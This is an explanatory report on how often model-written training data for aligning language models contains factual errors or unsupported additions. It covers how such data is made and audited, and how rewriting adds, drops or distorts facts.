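# Hallucinations in model-written training data for alignment

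## What does it mean for a model to write training data, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

Model-written training data, or synthetic data, is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model, sometimes the same one. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers need many examples of good behaviour to turn such a program into a helpful, honest and safe assistant, a goal known as alignment. People used to write most of these examples. *Autodata* (2026), a paper on automating this work, describes synthetic data as one of the central parts of this stage of training, especially where human-written examples are expensive, scarce or too easy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same shift away from human-written examples and warns that synthetic text tends to inherit errors and hallucinations,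 even when it starts from human-written material.

In this report, the generator is the model that writes or rewrites the training data, and the student is the model that developers train on that data.

### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model picks up broad knowledge of the world this way, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been through pre-training, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to a senator, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3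 405B, which has also been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with a response to each, and training makes the student more likely to produce every token of the given response, which Lambert calls a per-token update. If a response contains a wrong year, the student is trained to reproduce it like any other token, and the procedure has no separate signal for whether the year is right.

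Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. They usually assume that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Developers then train the student to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

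Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains the attraction: reward models are hard to train, and a poor one can spoil everything that follows. DPO trains the student on the pairs themselves. It compares the student with a frozen reference model, normally the student as it stood before this stage. For a response y to a given prompt, the shift between the two models is

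$$s(y) = \log p_{\text{student}}(y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where p_student and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the response. The shift is positive when the response is more probable under the student than under the reference model. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the student near the reference. The quantity falls when the preferred response becomes more probable, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round get more weight.

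Each probability in these formulas is the probability of a whole response. So if a judge prefers a response for its clear layout and the response also contains a false date, training favours the false date as well as the layout.

### How a model supplies the data

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides the making of alignment data into producing candidate responses, evaluating them, and converting the evaluations into something an algorithm can train on. Language models can do the producing and the evaluating, in several ways:

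- Answering from scratch. A strong model receives "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?", and developers keep its answer as the response that the student should learn.
- Answering as the student itself. The student writes ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and developers train it on those that reach the right result.
- Rewriting an existing response for format or policy. A technician's rambling reply about a broken router becomes five numbered steps.
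- Critique and revision. A model drafts an answer to a request for help with a break-in, lists what is harmful in the draft, and writes a better one.
- Writing whole documents. A model produces a textbook chapter on photosynthesis.
- Choosing between responses. A model reads two replies to a worried patient and picks the kinder one.

The generator and the student can be the same model outside arithmetic too. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 52,000 instructions that GPT-3 had written, along with its answers. Only 54% of a checked sample was valid in every field.

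Critique and revision produces safety data, and its instructions contain little about facts. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic started from a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended a made-up app, VeryEasyHack. The researchers then gave it a pre-written instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. They next told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. The team generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random on 16 written principles, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the results together with ordinary helpful answers.

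The finished refusal makes a claim about the law that could be right or wrong for a given country. The principles all concerned harm, so a revision could satisfy every one of them and still get the law wrong. When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm, but it doesn't show whether the revised answers are accurate, since the team scored them for harmlessness and helpfulness.

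Asking for a whole document can also lead a model to add details that its source doesn't contain. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) includes such a prompt, though for pre-training rather than alignment. It tells a model to turn any document into a Wikipedia-style article "of the same content", and also asks for a "Long article with full length and complete details". If the source is only three lines long, the generator can hardly do both, and the easiest way to reach full length is to add details from memory.

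A model that chooses between responses, called a judge, may write no factual text. Bai and colleagues showed their judge a conversation, one of the principles and two responses labelled A and B, then used the probabilities it gave to the two letters as the preference label. A judge can still introduce mistakes through its choice, by preferring the more confident of two answers when that answer is false. It also cannot correct errors in the responses it is given. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* points out that alignment operates only on sampled responses, so if both candidates contain the same wrong date, the preferred one contains it too.

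### False claims and unsupported claims

Researchers use "hallucination" for two faults. In older work on translation and summarisation, it usually meant that a text departed from its source. In their review *Cognitive Mirage*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that work on large language models puts more weight on whether the output agrees with the facts. A definition that covers both uses is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support, but for training data the two faults need separate names.

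A factual error is a claim that is false about the world. An unsupported addition is a claim in a rewritten text that its source does not contain, though the claim may be true. In their review, Ye and colleagues report that such additions have been divided into factual and non-factual ones, and observe that the factual ones may even help a reader understand. If the source gives a wrong date, a faithful rewrite will repeat it, producing a factual error that the source supports. A rewrite can also contradict its source, which Ye and colleagues count as a separate type.

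Counting either fault requires a unit, and the sentence is too large. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a sentence by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. They therefore split a text into what they call atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. Since many of these turn out to be false, atomic claim is the safer term. Factual precision is then the number of correct claims divided by the number of all claims. In their notation, for a response y with the set of claims A_y,

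$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the symbol 𝕀 counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and C is a knowledge source that the evaluator has chosen to trust. A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts that it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same definition and describes the work as two steps, extracting the claims and then validating each one.

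Min and colleagues tried the measure on biographies of 183 people, with English Wikipedia as C and human annotators as the checkers. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Models have changed a great deal since, so these scores are out of date, but the measure is still useful.

The measure has limits that matter for training data. It uses "supported by C" as a proxy for "true", but a claim can be one without being the other. For example, the annotators marked as unsupported a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page did not mention it, although the newspaper's page did. The measure also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine. It does not account for what a text leaves out either, so a model that says very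 little or declines the hard questions can score well.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a generator to rewrite this source in a fuller style: "The Commodore 64 went on sale in 1982 and had 64 KB of memory." The generator returns: "The Commodore 64 went on sale in August 1982 for $595. It had 64 KB of memory and an 8-bit processor from Intel." The rewrite reads well and contains six atomic claims.

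| Claim | In the source? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It went on sale in 1982 | Yes | Yes |
| It had 64 KB of memory | Yes | Yes |
| The month was August | No | Yes |
| The price was $595 | No | Yes |
| The processor was an 8-bit one | No | Yes |
| Intel made the processor | No | No |

The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Commodore 64*, confirms the year, the memory and the price. Volume shipments began in August. The claim about Intel is false, because the processor was the 6510, an 8-bit chip from MOS Technology, which Commodore owned. Factual precision is therefore 5/6, or 83%, and support by the source is 2/6, or 33%. Both scores are calculated the same way, but C is reference works on computing for factual precision and the developer's two-fact sentence for support by the source. The rewrite has four unsupported additions, one of which is a factual error.

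The developer should worry about different figures depending on what the data is for. If it is meant to teach a student model to summarise documents faithfully, 2/6 is a bad result, and the three true additions are also faults. If it is meant to teach the student to answer questions about old computers, the one false claim is the more obvious problem.

Even this small example requires judgement. A hobbyist's page with the same title as the museum's, *Commodore 64*, gives September as the release month. An evaluator who relied on it would mark the August claim wrong and arrive at 4/6. Min and colleagues assume that the knowledge source does not conflict with itself, but here two ordinary references do conflict. The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. If the last two claims were combined into "it had an 8-bit Intel processor", precision would drop to 4/5. Adding four more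 true details would raise it from 5/6 to 9/10, even with the Intel error still in place.

### Three questions about every claim

Checking whether a claim is true takes evidence from outside the training example, and references can be missing or in conflict. It is easier to check whether the source supports the claim, because that takes only the source and the rewrite, but this test doesn't apply when the generator answered without a source.

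An unfamiliar fact is a claim, true or false, that the student model had not learned before fine-tuning. The same sentence giving the Commodore 64's price as $595 may be familiar to a student that saw the price many times in pre-training and unfamiliar to a smaller one that never learned it. The developer can't tell which is the case by reading the data, and has to ask each student for the price before fine-tuning starts.

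## How often does model-written training data contain errors?

Researchers have measured error rates in individual model-written datasets, but not in model-written training data as a whole. They check a sample of examples from a dataset and report the share that fails. Published failure rates range from about 7% to about half, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the checkers counted as a failure.

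### Two early audits

Wang and colleagues sampled 200 of the instructions that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct, each with one input and output, and one author judged every part. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was a correct and acceptable response in 58%. All three parts met these criteria in 54% of cases.

The 46% includes more than factual errors. An output fails this review if it is false, ignores half of the instruction, or puts the wrong label on a film review. Outputs averaged only 19 words, so many contained few facts to get wrong. Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples were still useful because they had the right format or were partly correct. That argument is reasonable for data meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but weak if the student model also learns facts from it.

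Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) looked at facts more directly in *DoG-Instruct*. They aimed to base training data on human documents instead of a model's memory. They had GPT-4 write over 3,000 examples of how to turn a document into an instruction and a response. They trained a Llama 2 model on these examples and gave it 20,000 human-written documents from Wikipedia, WikiHow, GitHub and other sources. After they filtered out instruction-response pairs that shared too few words with their document, 12,426 pairs remained.

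DoG-Instruct compared its dataset with other instruction datasets by sampling 50 examples from each and looking up the evidence with search engines. It counted a response as hallucinated if it contained factual errors. The rate was 22% for Alpaca-GPT-4 and 18% for Evol-Instruct, which models wrote from scratch. It was 14% for LongForm, 12% for an unofficial copy of Humpback and 12% for DoG-Instruct, which all start from human documents. The rate was 20% for the examples GPT-4 wrote to train the paper's Llama model, most of which were reworked Alpaca data.

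Chen and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A generator with a source document can copy names and dates from it, but one without a source has to supply them from memory, and it will produce a likely-looking date whether or not it has learned the right one. In LongForm and Humpback, however, the responses are human documents and the model wrote only the instructions, so the errors in those two sets are probably human ones. A generator that stays close to its documents will also reproduce their errors.

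The samples are also small. The 22% and 12% rates represent 11 and 6 responses. Pooling the sets gives 20 faulty responses out of 100 for writing from scratch and 19 out of 150 for human documents. Chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in eight. The evaluation took about eight hours of work for 300 examples, or about 96 seconds each, so the checkers probably missed some of the subtler errors.

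### Audits of newer data

Much recent training data consists of worked solutions by strong reasoning models. *OPV* (2025) checked 674,000 mathematical entries in one open dataset of this kind, AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled, using a verifier, a model trained to locate faulty steps in a solution. The verifier ran eight times on each entry, and the 53,700 entries (8.0%) in which at least six runs reported an error were flagged. People then read 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed errors in 44. Applying that share to all the flagged entries gives an estimated error rate of 7.0%. The true rate is likely to be higher because the estimate leaves out errors that the verifier missed.

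The human readers attributed 19 of the 50 flagged solutions to hallucination. These solutions departed from their source, the question, by altering the problem or adding a false condition to it. If the sample is typical, about 3% of all entries have this fault. The other common fault was bad logic, which appeared in 24 solutions. Developers often filter such data by comparing the final answer with a reference, but a solution with a broken argument can still pass that test.

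The reported error rate is far higher for s1K, an open set of 1,000 hard questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, says around half of the set's answers are wrong. According to the original paper, *s1* (2025), Claude 3.7 graded each attempt by comparing it with a known correct answer. The set's makers chose hard questions and kept the wrong answers in, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a Gemini model errs on ordinary questions.

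Other teams built narrower datasets and had people check them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming-contest tasks with solutions in *X-Coder*. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) covers logic puzzles, and *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) covers study questions built from textbooks. *QUEST* (2026) covers research tasks, some of which require a long report with citations.

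| Audit | What people checked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 150 programming tasks | 12.7% of solutions wrong; 10% of tasks not well defined |
| *Scaling the Scaling Logic* | 100 families of puzzles | 10% failed on answer correctness; 15% unusable overall |
| *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* | 500 question-and-answer entries | 8.6% with factual errors or hallucinations; 0.4% badly formatted |
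| *QUEST* | 100 open-ended research tasks | 8 faults, none of them described as a false claim |

In the X-Coder audit, 19 of the 150 solutions were wrong even though they had already passed an elaborate check. For each task, several models wrote candidate programs. Wu and colleagues ran all the programs on the same test inputs and took the most common output as the correct one. They then kept the program that did best on these tests, with extra weight for hard cases, and confirmed the choice on held-out tests. Voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of the programs share, for instance because the models all misread an ambiguous task. The expected test outputs were wrong equally often. Wu and colleagues also report a filtering fix, so the final data may be cleaner than the audited sample.

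The largest sample comes from pre-training data. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), which is part of Yang's dissertation, describes a generator trained on pairs of related web documents. Given one document, the generator writes another that might accompany it. A language model judged 10,000 documents from each source and sorted them into three groups.

| Source | Factuality undefined | No factual error | Factual error |
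|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Synthetic, smaller seed corpus | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
| Synthetic, larger seed corpus | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

About a third of the documents in each sample had no factual claims to judge. Leaving them out raises the error rates to 2.6%, 23.0% and 12.7%. The same judge read all three samples, so the rates in the table can be compared, and they are much higher for synthetic documents than for real ones. The researchers link the fall from 15.09% to 8.65% to the larger amount of seed data. But their generator began as a model pre-trained on the same corpus, so a larger corpus also gave it more knowledge to write from, which could also have reduced the errors.

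### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These figures don't establish whether synthetic web documents (8.65%) are more accurate than human documents turned into training examples (12 to 14% in the DoG-Instruct audit), because both the documents and the methods of checking them differ. The judge that gave 8.65% found errors in only 1.81% of real web pages, while people with search engines found errors several times as often in human-written responses. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the documents and how much from the checking.

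The accuracy of model judges also depends on their set-up. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), researchers asked three models to judge the factuality of continuations of 200 web texts, using several versions of the prompt. The judges did better when they could see the original, typically human-written continuation. An audit may therefore find a different error rate in the same data depending on whether it supplies a reference. Human checks vary too, at least in how long they take. *QUEST* reports that one of its more structured tasks could take over an hour to inspect, while the DoG-Instruct audit took a minute and a half per example.

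The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports errors in 27.5% of 40 university-advice answers when only clear falsehoods count, and in 40% when less certain ones count too. *StethoLM* (2026), a paper on a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, sorts the faults in its model-written examples by kind. A response might contradict the recorded diagnosis, describe a sound that the annotations don't mention, or add a clinical interpretation that is plausible but unsupported. An auditor who counts only contradictions could report a lower rate than one who also counts unsupported additions.

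Audits of preference pairs usually measure how often the labels agree with people's judgments, not whether the responses are factually correct. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites agreement of only 59 to 68% for UltraFeedback, an open dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. When GPT-4 and a person disagree, GPT-4 may have preferred a false answer, or the person may just have liked a shorter one.

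The subject of the data also matters. A contest program's output is either right or wrong, but a page of career advice may contain claims that nobody can settle. Large training sets mix such subjects. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mixture has 939,344 examples, including general chat, knowledge questions, mathematics, code, safety refusals and many languages. A single error rate for the whole mixture would average over very different kinds of data, and a sample of 50 examples might contain only a handful of refusals. Fact-checks of such broad mixtures are hard to find, although the data developers use for alignment resembles these mixtures more than it resembles a set of logic puzzles.

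Data from human sources may also contain many errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. The auditing models judged that 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks (48%) had tests that reject a valid fix, or 43% counting only the cases on which both families of auditing models agreed. These are faulty tests rather than false statements, so this figure can't be compared directly with the others either. But the error rate of a model-written set is hard to interpret without a human-made set checked in the same way.

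### From claims to responses

The unit of counting can change an error rate more than any of this. Most of the audits above count an example as faulty if it contains at least one error. Others count single claims, as FActScore does. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), for example, measures the share of claims in a rewritten medical note that follow from the original. The logic-puzzle audit uses a larger unit, the puzzle family. Each family is a program that can generate many puzzles, so one bad family can put any number of wrong answers into the training data.

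Suppose that a share p of all claims is false and that each response contains n claims. If errors strike independently, the probability that a response contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A dataset with 98% factual precision can still have errors in about a third of its responses. If each response contains 20 claims and errors are independent, the share of responses with at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The DoG-Instruct audit found errors in 22% of Alpaca-GPT-4 responses. If those responses had contained 20 claims each, that rate would correspond to about 1.2% of claims being false.

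Independence is a strong assumption, because a generator that knows little about a subject is likely to make several mistakes in one response. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives some evidence of this from 40 answers that AI tools wrote about a set of documents. Only 12 contained a hallucination, but those usually contained more than one, with an average of 1.5 for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini. The samples are tiny and the answers were not training data, but clustering on this scale would change the result considerably. If 2% of claims are false, a response of 20 claims has 0.4 errors on average. If each affected response had four errors, only 10% of responses would contain any; if each had 1.5 on average, 27% would. Without any assumption about clustering, the share of responses with errors must lie between 2%, where every claim in an affected response is false, and 40%, where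 no response has more than one error.

A medical dataset shows how wide this range can be. *DR.EHR* (2025) used a language model to list the diseases, procedures and drugs relevant to short excerpts from patient records, as training data for a search system. A medical student checked 831 items from 50 excerpts and accepted 709, or 85%. Most of the 122 rejected items were irrelevant to the record. About 93% of the excerpts would contain at least one bad item if the errors were independent, but only about eight of the 50 (16%) would if the errors were as concentrated as possible.

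Whether to measure errors per claim or per response depends on what the developer plans to do. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on every token, so the share of false claims better indicates how much falsehood the student is trained on. A developer who wants to discard faulty examples needs the rate per response. In the independent case, discarding every response that contains an error would remove a third of the dataset, even though 98% of the claims were true.

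## What happens to the facts when a model rewrites an existing response?

Rewriting an existing response is sometimes clearly a safer way to make training data, because the facts are already in the prompt and the model only needs to change the wording or layout. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-70B-chat when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made any recordings on the tour. Answering from memory, the model said 1971 and described two live recordings, one of them a Grammy winner. When the researchers gave it a web page on the subject to rewrite, it answered November 1990, the date on the page, and correctly copied the names of the two recorded symphonies, the producer and the engineers.

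A model that rewrites a text still generates every token of the new version. Those tokens depend on the source and on what the model has learned about how a press release or a hospital note usually reads. If the source lacks a detail that such texts normally contain, the model may well add one.

### Turning web pages into responses

Nguyen and colleagues developed instruction back-and-forth translation to get responses as varied as web text and as tidy as an assistant's answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a human-written dataset, to write a question that a given text would answer. They then applied it to documents from Dolma, an open collection of web text. A second model scored each pair from 1 to 5 on how well the question and document matched, and only pairs that scored 5 were kept (about 14% of the pool). Finally, Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote each remaining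 document as a response to its question.

The rewriting prompt told the model to copy text where possible and "try not to add new facts", but it also asked for an engaging, insightful answer that reflected expert knowledge. These demands conflict when the source is very short, as do those in the prompt for long Wikipedia-style articles.

### How the facts change

Added detail is the easiest error to spot. One of the Dolma documents is a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of Shazam, a music app. The rewrite is a full press release with quotations from the chief executives of both companies, a list of the app's features and a short history of its place in the App Store. The source supports none of this. The model probably added the quotations because real press releases contain them.

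Models make the same kind of addition when they rewrite medical text. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts of their symptoms in a more clinical style and added details that a clinical summary should contain, such as an age in years. The share of rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% for one Gemma model to 39% for one Ministral model. In an audited sample, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer to the medical question by about one percentage point. The rewrites were a third to almost a half shorter than the originals, so a developer can't rely on length to find additions.

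Rewrites also tend to drop hedges and conditions, which is harder to notice. Another Dolma document, an article about light rail in San Jose, says that a planned extension would attract "only about 200 new riders", and the rewrite gives the number as 200. The article says that a different rail extension, still at the planning stage, would duplicate an existing line, and the rewrite says that it will. A first-person passage about how slowly the trains ran in 1990, and still run, becomes a statement that they move slowly through downtown. These changes matter little to a reader curious about trains, but in medical advice the same kind of change could turn a qualified reassurance into "completely safe".

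The light-rail rewrite also attributes the low ridership to the system mainly serving the city centre and nearby neighbourhoods. The article doesn't give this reason, and even mentions that the system had expanded to Mountain View and two other areas.

Of these two pairs and the orchestra pair, only the Shazam pair had the top score required to pass the filter. The score is based on comparing the question with the web page before any rewriting, so it can't reflect what the rewriter will add. Three printed examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but they show that filtering for relevance doesn't remove the need to check the rewritten text.

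A rewriter can also change a number or a name, or attach it to the wrong thing. In one rewritten hospital note, a blood pressure reading of 142 became a respiration rate of 142 breaths a minute. In another, the physical therapists who had cleared a patient for discharge became occupational therapists.

Finally, a rewriter can replace a correct result with a wrong one. Suppose a worked solution correctly counts 112 numbers. A model asked to set it out in numbered steps may redo the multiplication as it writes and get 122 by mistake. The risk is higher if the instructions tell it to make sure the answer is correct, because a model that mistakenly gets a different answer then has a reason to change the original.

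Rewriters sometimes omit facts by design. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes one that removes claims the student does not recall, including true ones such as how much a groundhog eats in a day.

### What the win rates measure

Nguyen and colleagues tested models trained on their rewritten responses but did not count factual errors in the responses themselves. A Llama-2-70B model fine-tuned on 51,200 rewritten responses beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 91.7% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained on web documents without rewriting won 87.4%. In a smaller comparison on the same instructions, training on rewritten responses gave a win rate of 90.2%, and training on answers that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote from scratch gave 87.6%.

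These are good results for general quality, but a win doesn't show that an answer is accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 70B model scored 62.8% after training on the filtered web documents and 61.4% after training on the rewritten versions. The 7B model's scores differed by about as much in the other direction, so the test shows no clear harm or benefit from rewriting.

Some evidence suggests that the rewriter's own knowledge gets into the text. The researchers compared sets of responses using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Two samples of answers written from scratch scored 0.96. From-scratch answers scored only 0.03 against the original web pages, but 0.34 against rewrites of those pages. Rewriting therefore moved the text some way towards what the model would have written without a source. MAUVE reflects both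 style and content, so much of this shift could be a change of tone. But rewrites by a smaller model also made worse training data, and the researchers suggest that a good rewriter may need to hold a lot of knowledge itself. It would be odd for a rewriter to need that knowledge if it only rearranged what was on the page.

The paper acknowledges that both the web text and the rewriting could make the student more likely to hallucinate, and leaves checking the information to future work.

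### ReAlign, a method with more safeguards

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) presents a more controlled procedure called ReAlign. It starts from responses that are already in an instruction dataset and works as follows:

1. A classifier assigns each query to one of 46 tasks, such as writing an email, verifying a fact or solving a maths puzzle. People wrote a format for each task. The one for maths puzzles asks for a brief analysis, a step-by-step solution, an explanation and then the result.
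2. For five tasks that depend on knowledge of the world, such as open questions and fact verification, the system searches Google and keeps the top five snippets as evidence.
3. The rewriter, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first decides whether the format suits the query. If it doesn't, the model copies the original response. If it does, the model rewrites the response, with instructions to alter only the format and keep the meaning and information intact. Some tasks, including stories and poems, skip the rewriting altogether.
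4. Fixed rules then look for failed rewrites. The original response stays if the new one is less than half its length, or if only one of the two contains code. For exam questions outside mathematics, the rules also reject a rewrite that lacks the correct result.

The decision in the third step means that many responses are not rewritten, and a response that the model copies word for word can't gain errors. By the paper's measure, ReAlign substantially changed 28.5% of the responses in Open-Platypus, a set of mostly human-written science and logic questions, and 15.9% of those in No Robots, a set written entirely by people.

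The other safeguards also have gaps. The classifier chose the right task for 78% of its 143 test questions, and if it assigns a factual question to the wrong task, the system may not run a search. The length rule catches rewrites that lose most of the original text but doesn't limit additions. The system also generated two rewrites each time and kept the longer one, which if anything favours additions. As the paper describes it, the rule about correct results doesn't cover mathematics, although the team rewrote every solution in two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, without checking whether the format suited the problem.

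When a model rewrites a response using web search results, whether an added fact is unsupported depends on which text counts as the source. In one example, the original response to the statement that a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors was the single word "True." The rewrite is a paragraph about scheduling, smartphones and a particular Roomba model. Nearly all of it is absent from the original response but present in the search snippets. The match with the snippets isn't perfect, though. One website had named the Roomba 694 as its own top pick for hardwood floors, but in the rewrite such models "are known as top choices".

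### What ReAlign's results show

The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. LLaMA-2-13B answered 46.77% of the test problems correctly after fine-tuning on the original solutions and 56.63% after fine-tuning on the ReAlign versions. The paper attributes the gain to reformatting alone, but the average solution grew from 131 tokens to 328, so the rewriter added about 60% of the final length.

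The extra length doesn't explain the improvement by itself. When GPT-3.5 Turbo added step-by-step explanations without the new format, the solutions were slightly longer still, at 342 tokens, but accuracy reached only 48.60%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the explanations lowered accuracy from 61.25% to 53.37%, while ReAlign raised it to 68.16%. Elsewhere the paper reports 57.62% for Mistral with the original solutions and 62.47% with the ReAlign versions, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The format seems to help a student learn arithmetic reasoning, but test accuracy can't show whether the rewritten solutions contain more mistakes than the originals.

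The paper also reports a factuality score. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on different versions of Open-Platypus, then asked each resulting model 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset with verified answers. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer. The last column below gives the average score on two harder benchmarks that the paper uses to test knowledge.

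| Version of Open-Platypus | Factuality score | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 39.65 |
| ReAlign | 5.5 | 41.35 |
| ReAlign without web retrieval | 5.3 | 40.6 |
| ReAlign with forced rewriting | 5.6 | 39.8 |

The paper credits retrieval for much of the improvement, which is consistent with the drop from 5.5 to 5.3 without it. The paper also suggests that forced rewriting scored highest because it put retrieved knowledge into more of the data. On the knowledge tests, however, forced rewriting lost nearly all of the gain.

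The gaps in the factuality score are also small for a sample of only 100 questions. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, each average would have a standard error of 0.3, about the size of the gaps themselves. Asking every model the same questions would reduce the noise in the comparison, but the paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

More importantly, the score measures the student's answers to new questions. Nobody counted the false claims in the rewritten responses and compared them with those in the originals. A student might score better because it has learned to answer directly and in full, using facts from its pre-training. The paper has evidence for something like this. On another dataset, Alpaca, rewriting only 5% of the responses produced 67% of the improvement in general alignment that the full procedure achieved. If so little data is enough to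 teach the style, a rewritten dataset could contain extra errors and still produce a student with a higher factuality score.

### Counting errors in the rewritten text

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education and background, and told it to preserve every fact. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 then compared all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals, looking for changes to details such as amounts, dates, responsibility and certainty.

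One of these auditors flagged a change that could reasonably affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other did so in 11.7% of the same rewrites, more than three times as many. Neither figure includes changes too minor to affect the outcome, such as a misspelt street name. The texts weren't training data, but the task was much the same as rewriting a response for style.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* checks rewritten hospital notes claim by claim. The researchers had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters paraphrase 4.6 million notes in "high-quality" English, either a whole note at a time or in chunks of about 150 words. They checked the output of two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on 25 notes. Gemini 2.5 models split each version into atomic claims and judged whether the other version supported them. Precision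 is the share of the rewrite's claims that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that survive in the rewrite. The researchers reported results separately for the five notes longer than 2,000 words.

| Rewriter and notes | Precision | Recall | Claims per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25 notes, whole | 90.3% | 58.7% | 68 |
| Llama, 5 long notes, whole | 90.4% | 30.9% | 101 |
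| Llama, 5 long notes, in chunks | 86.8% | 79.4% | 297 |
| Mistral, all 25 notes, whole | 97.2% | 81.2% | 105 |
| Mistral, 5 long notes, whole | 95.9% | 71.9% | 186 |
| Mistral, 5 long notes, in chunks | 93.8% | 77.9% | 251 |

Even with 97.2% of its claims supported, Mistral made about three unsupported claims in an average note, and Llama, with 90.3% supported, made between six and seven. But both models dropped far more claims than they added. Llama kept less than a third of the claims in the long notes when it rewrote them whole.

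Rewriting the note in chunks recovered much of the missing detail but introduced more errors. For Llama, the number of unsupported claims in a long note rose from about 10 to about 39, partly because the rewrite contained three times as many claims. The researchers explain that a model working on one chunk can't see the rest of the note, so it may, for example, invent a plausible reason for a treatment when the real one is in another chunk.

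Which method is better depends on the purpose. Whole-note rewriting might suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods, because a missing claim teaches the student nothing false. But omissions can also create falsehoods. One rewritten note states that all the samples of bone and cartilage showed a certain inflammation, when only some did.

One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, read examples of the claims that Gemini had rejected and sorted the errors into four types:

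- Misinterpretation of the context. An MRI scan "confirmed" a diagnosis that the original note treated only as likely.
- Confusion about time. A current smoker became a former smoker.
- Errors of measurement, such as the mistaken respiration rate.
- Fabrication. A note from which the hospital had removed the patient's name acquired a "Mr. John Doe".

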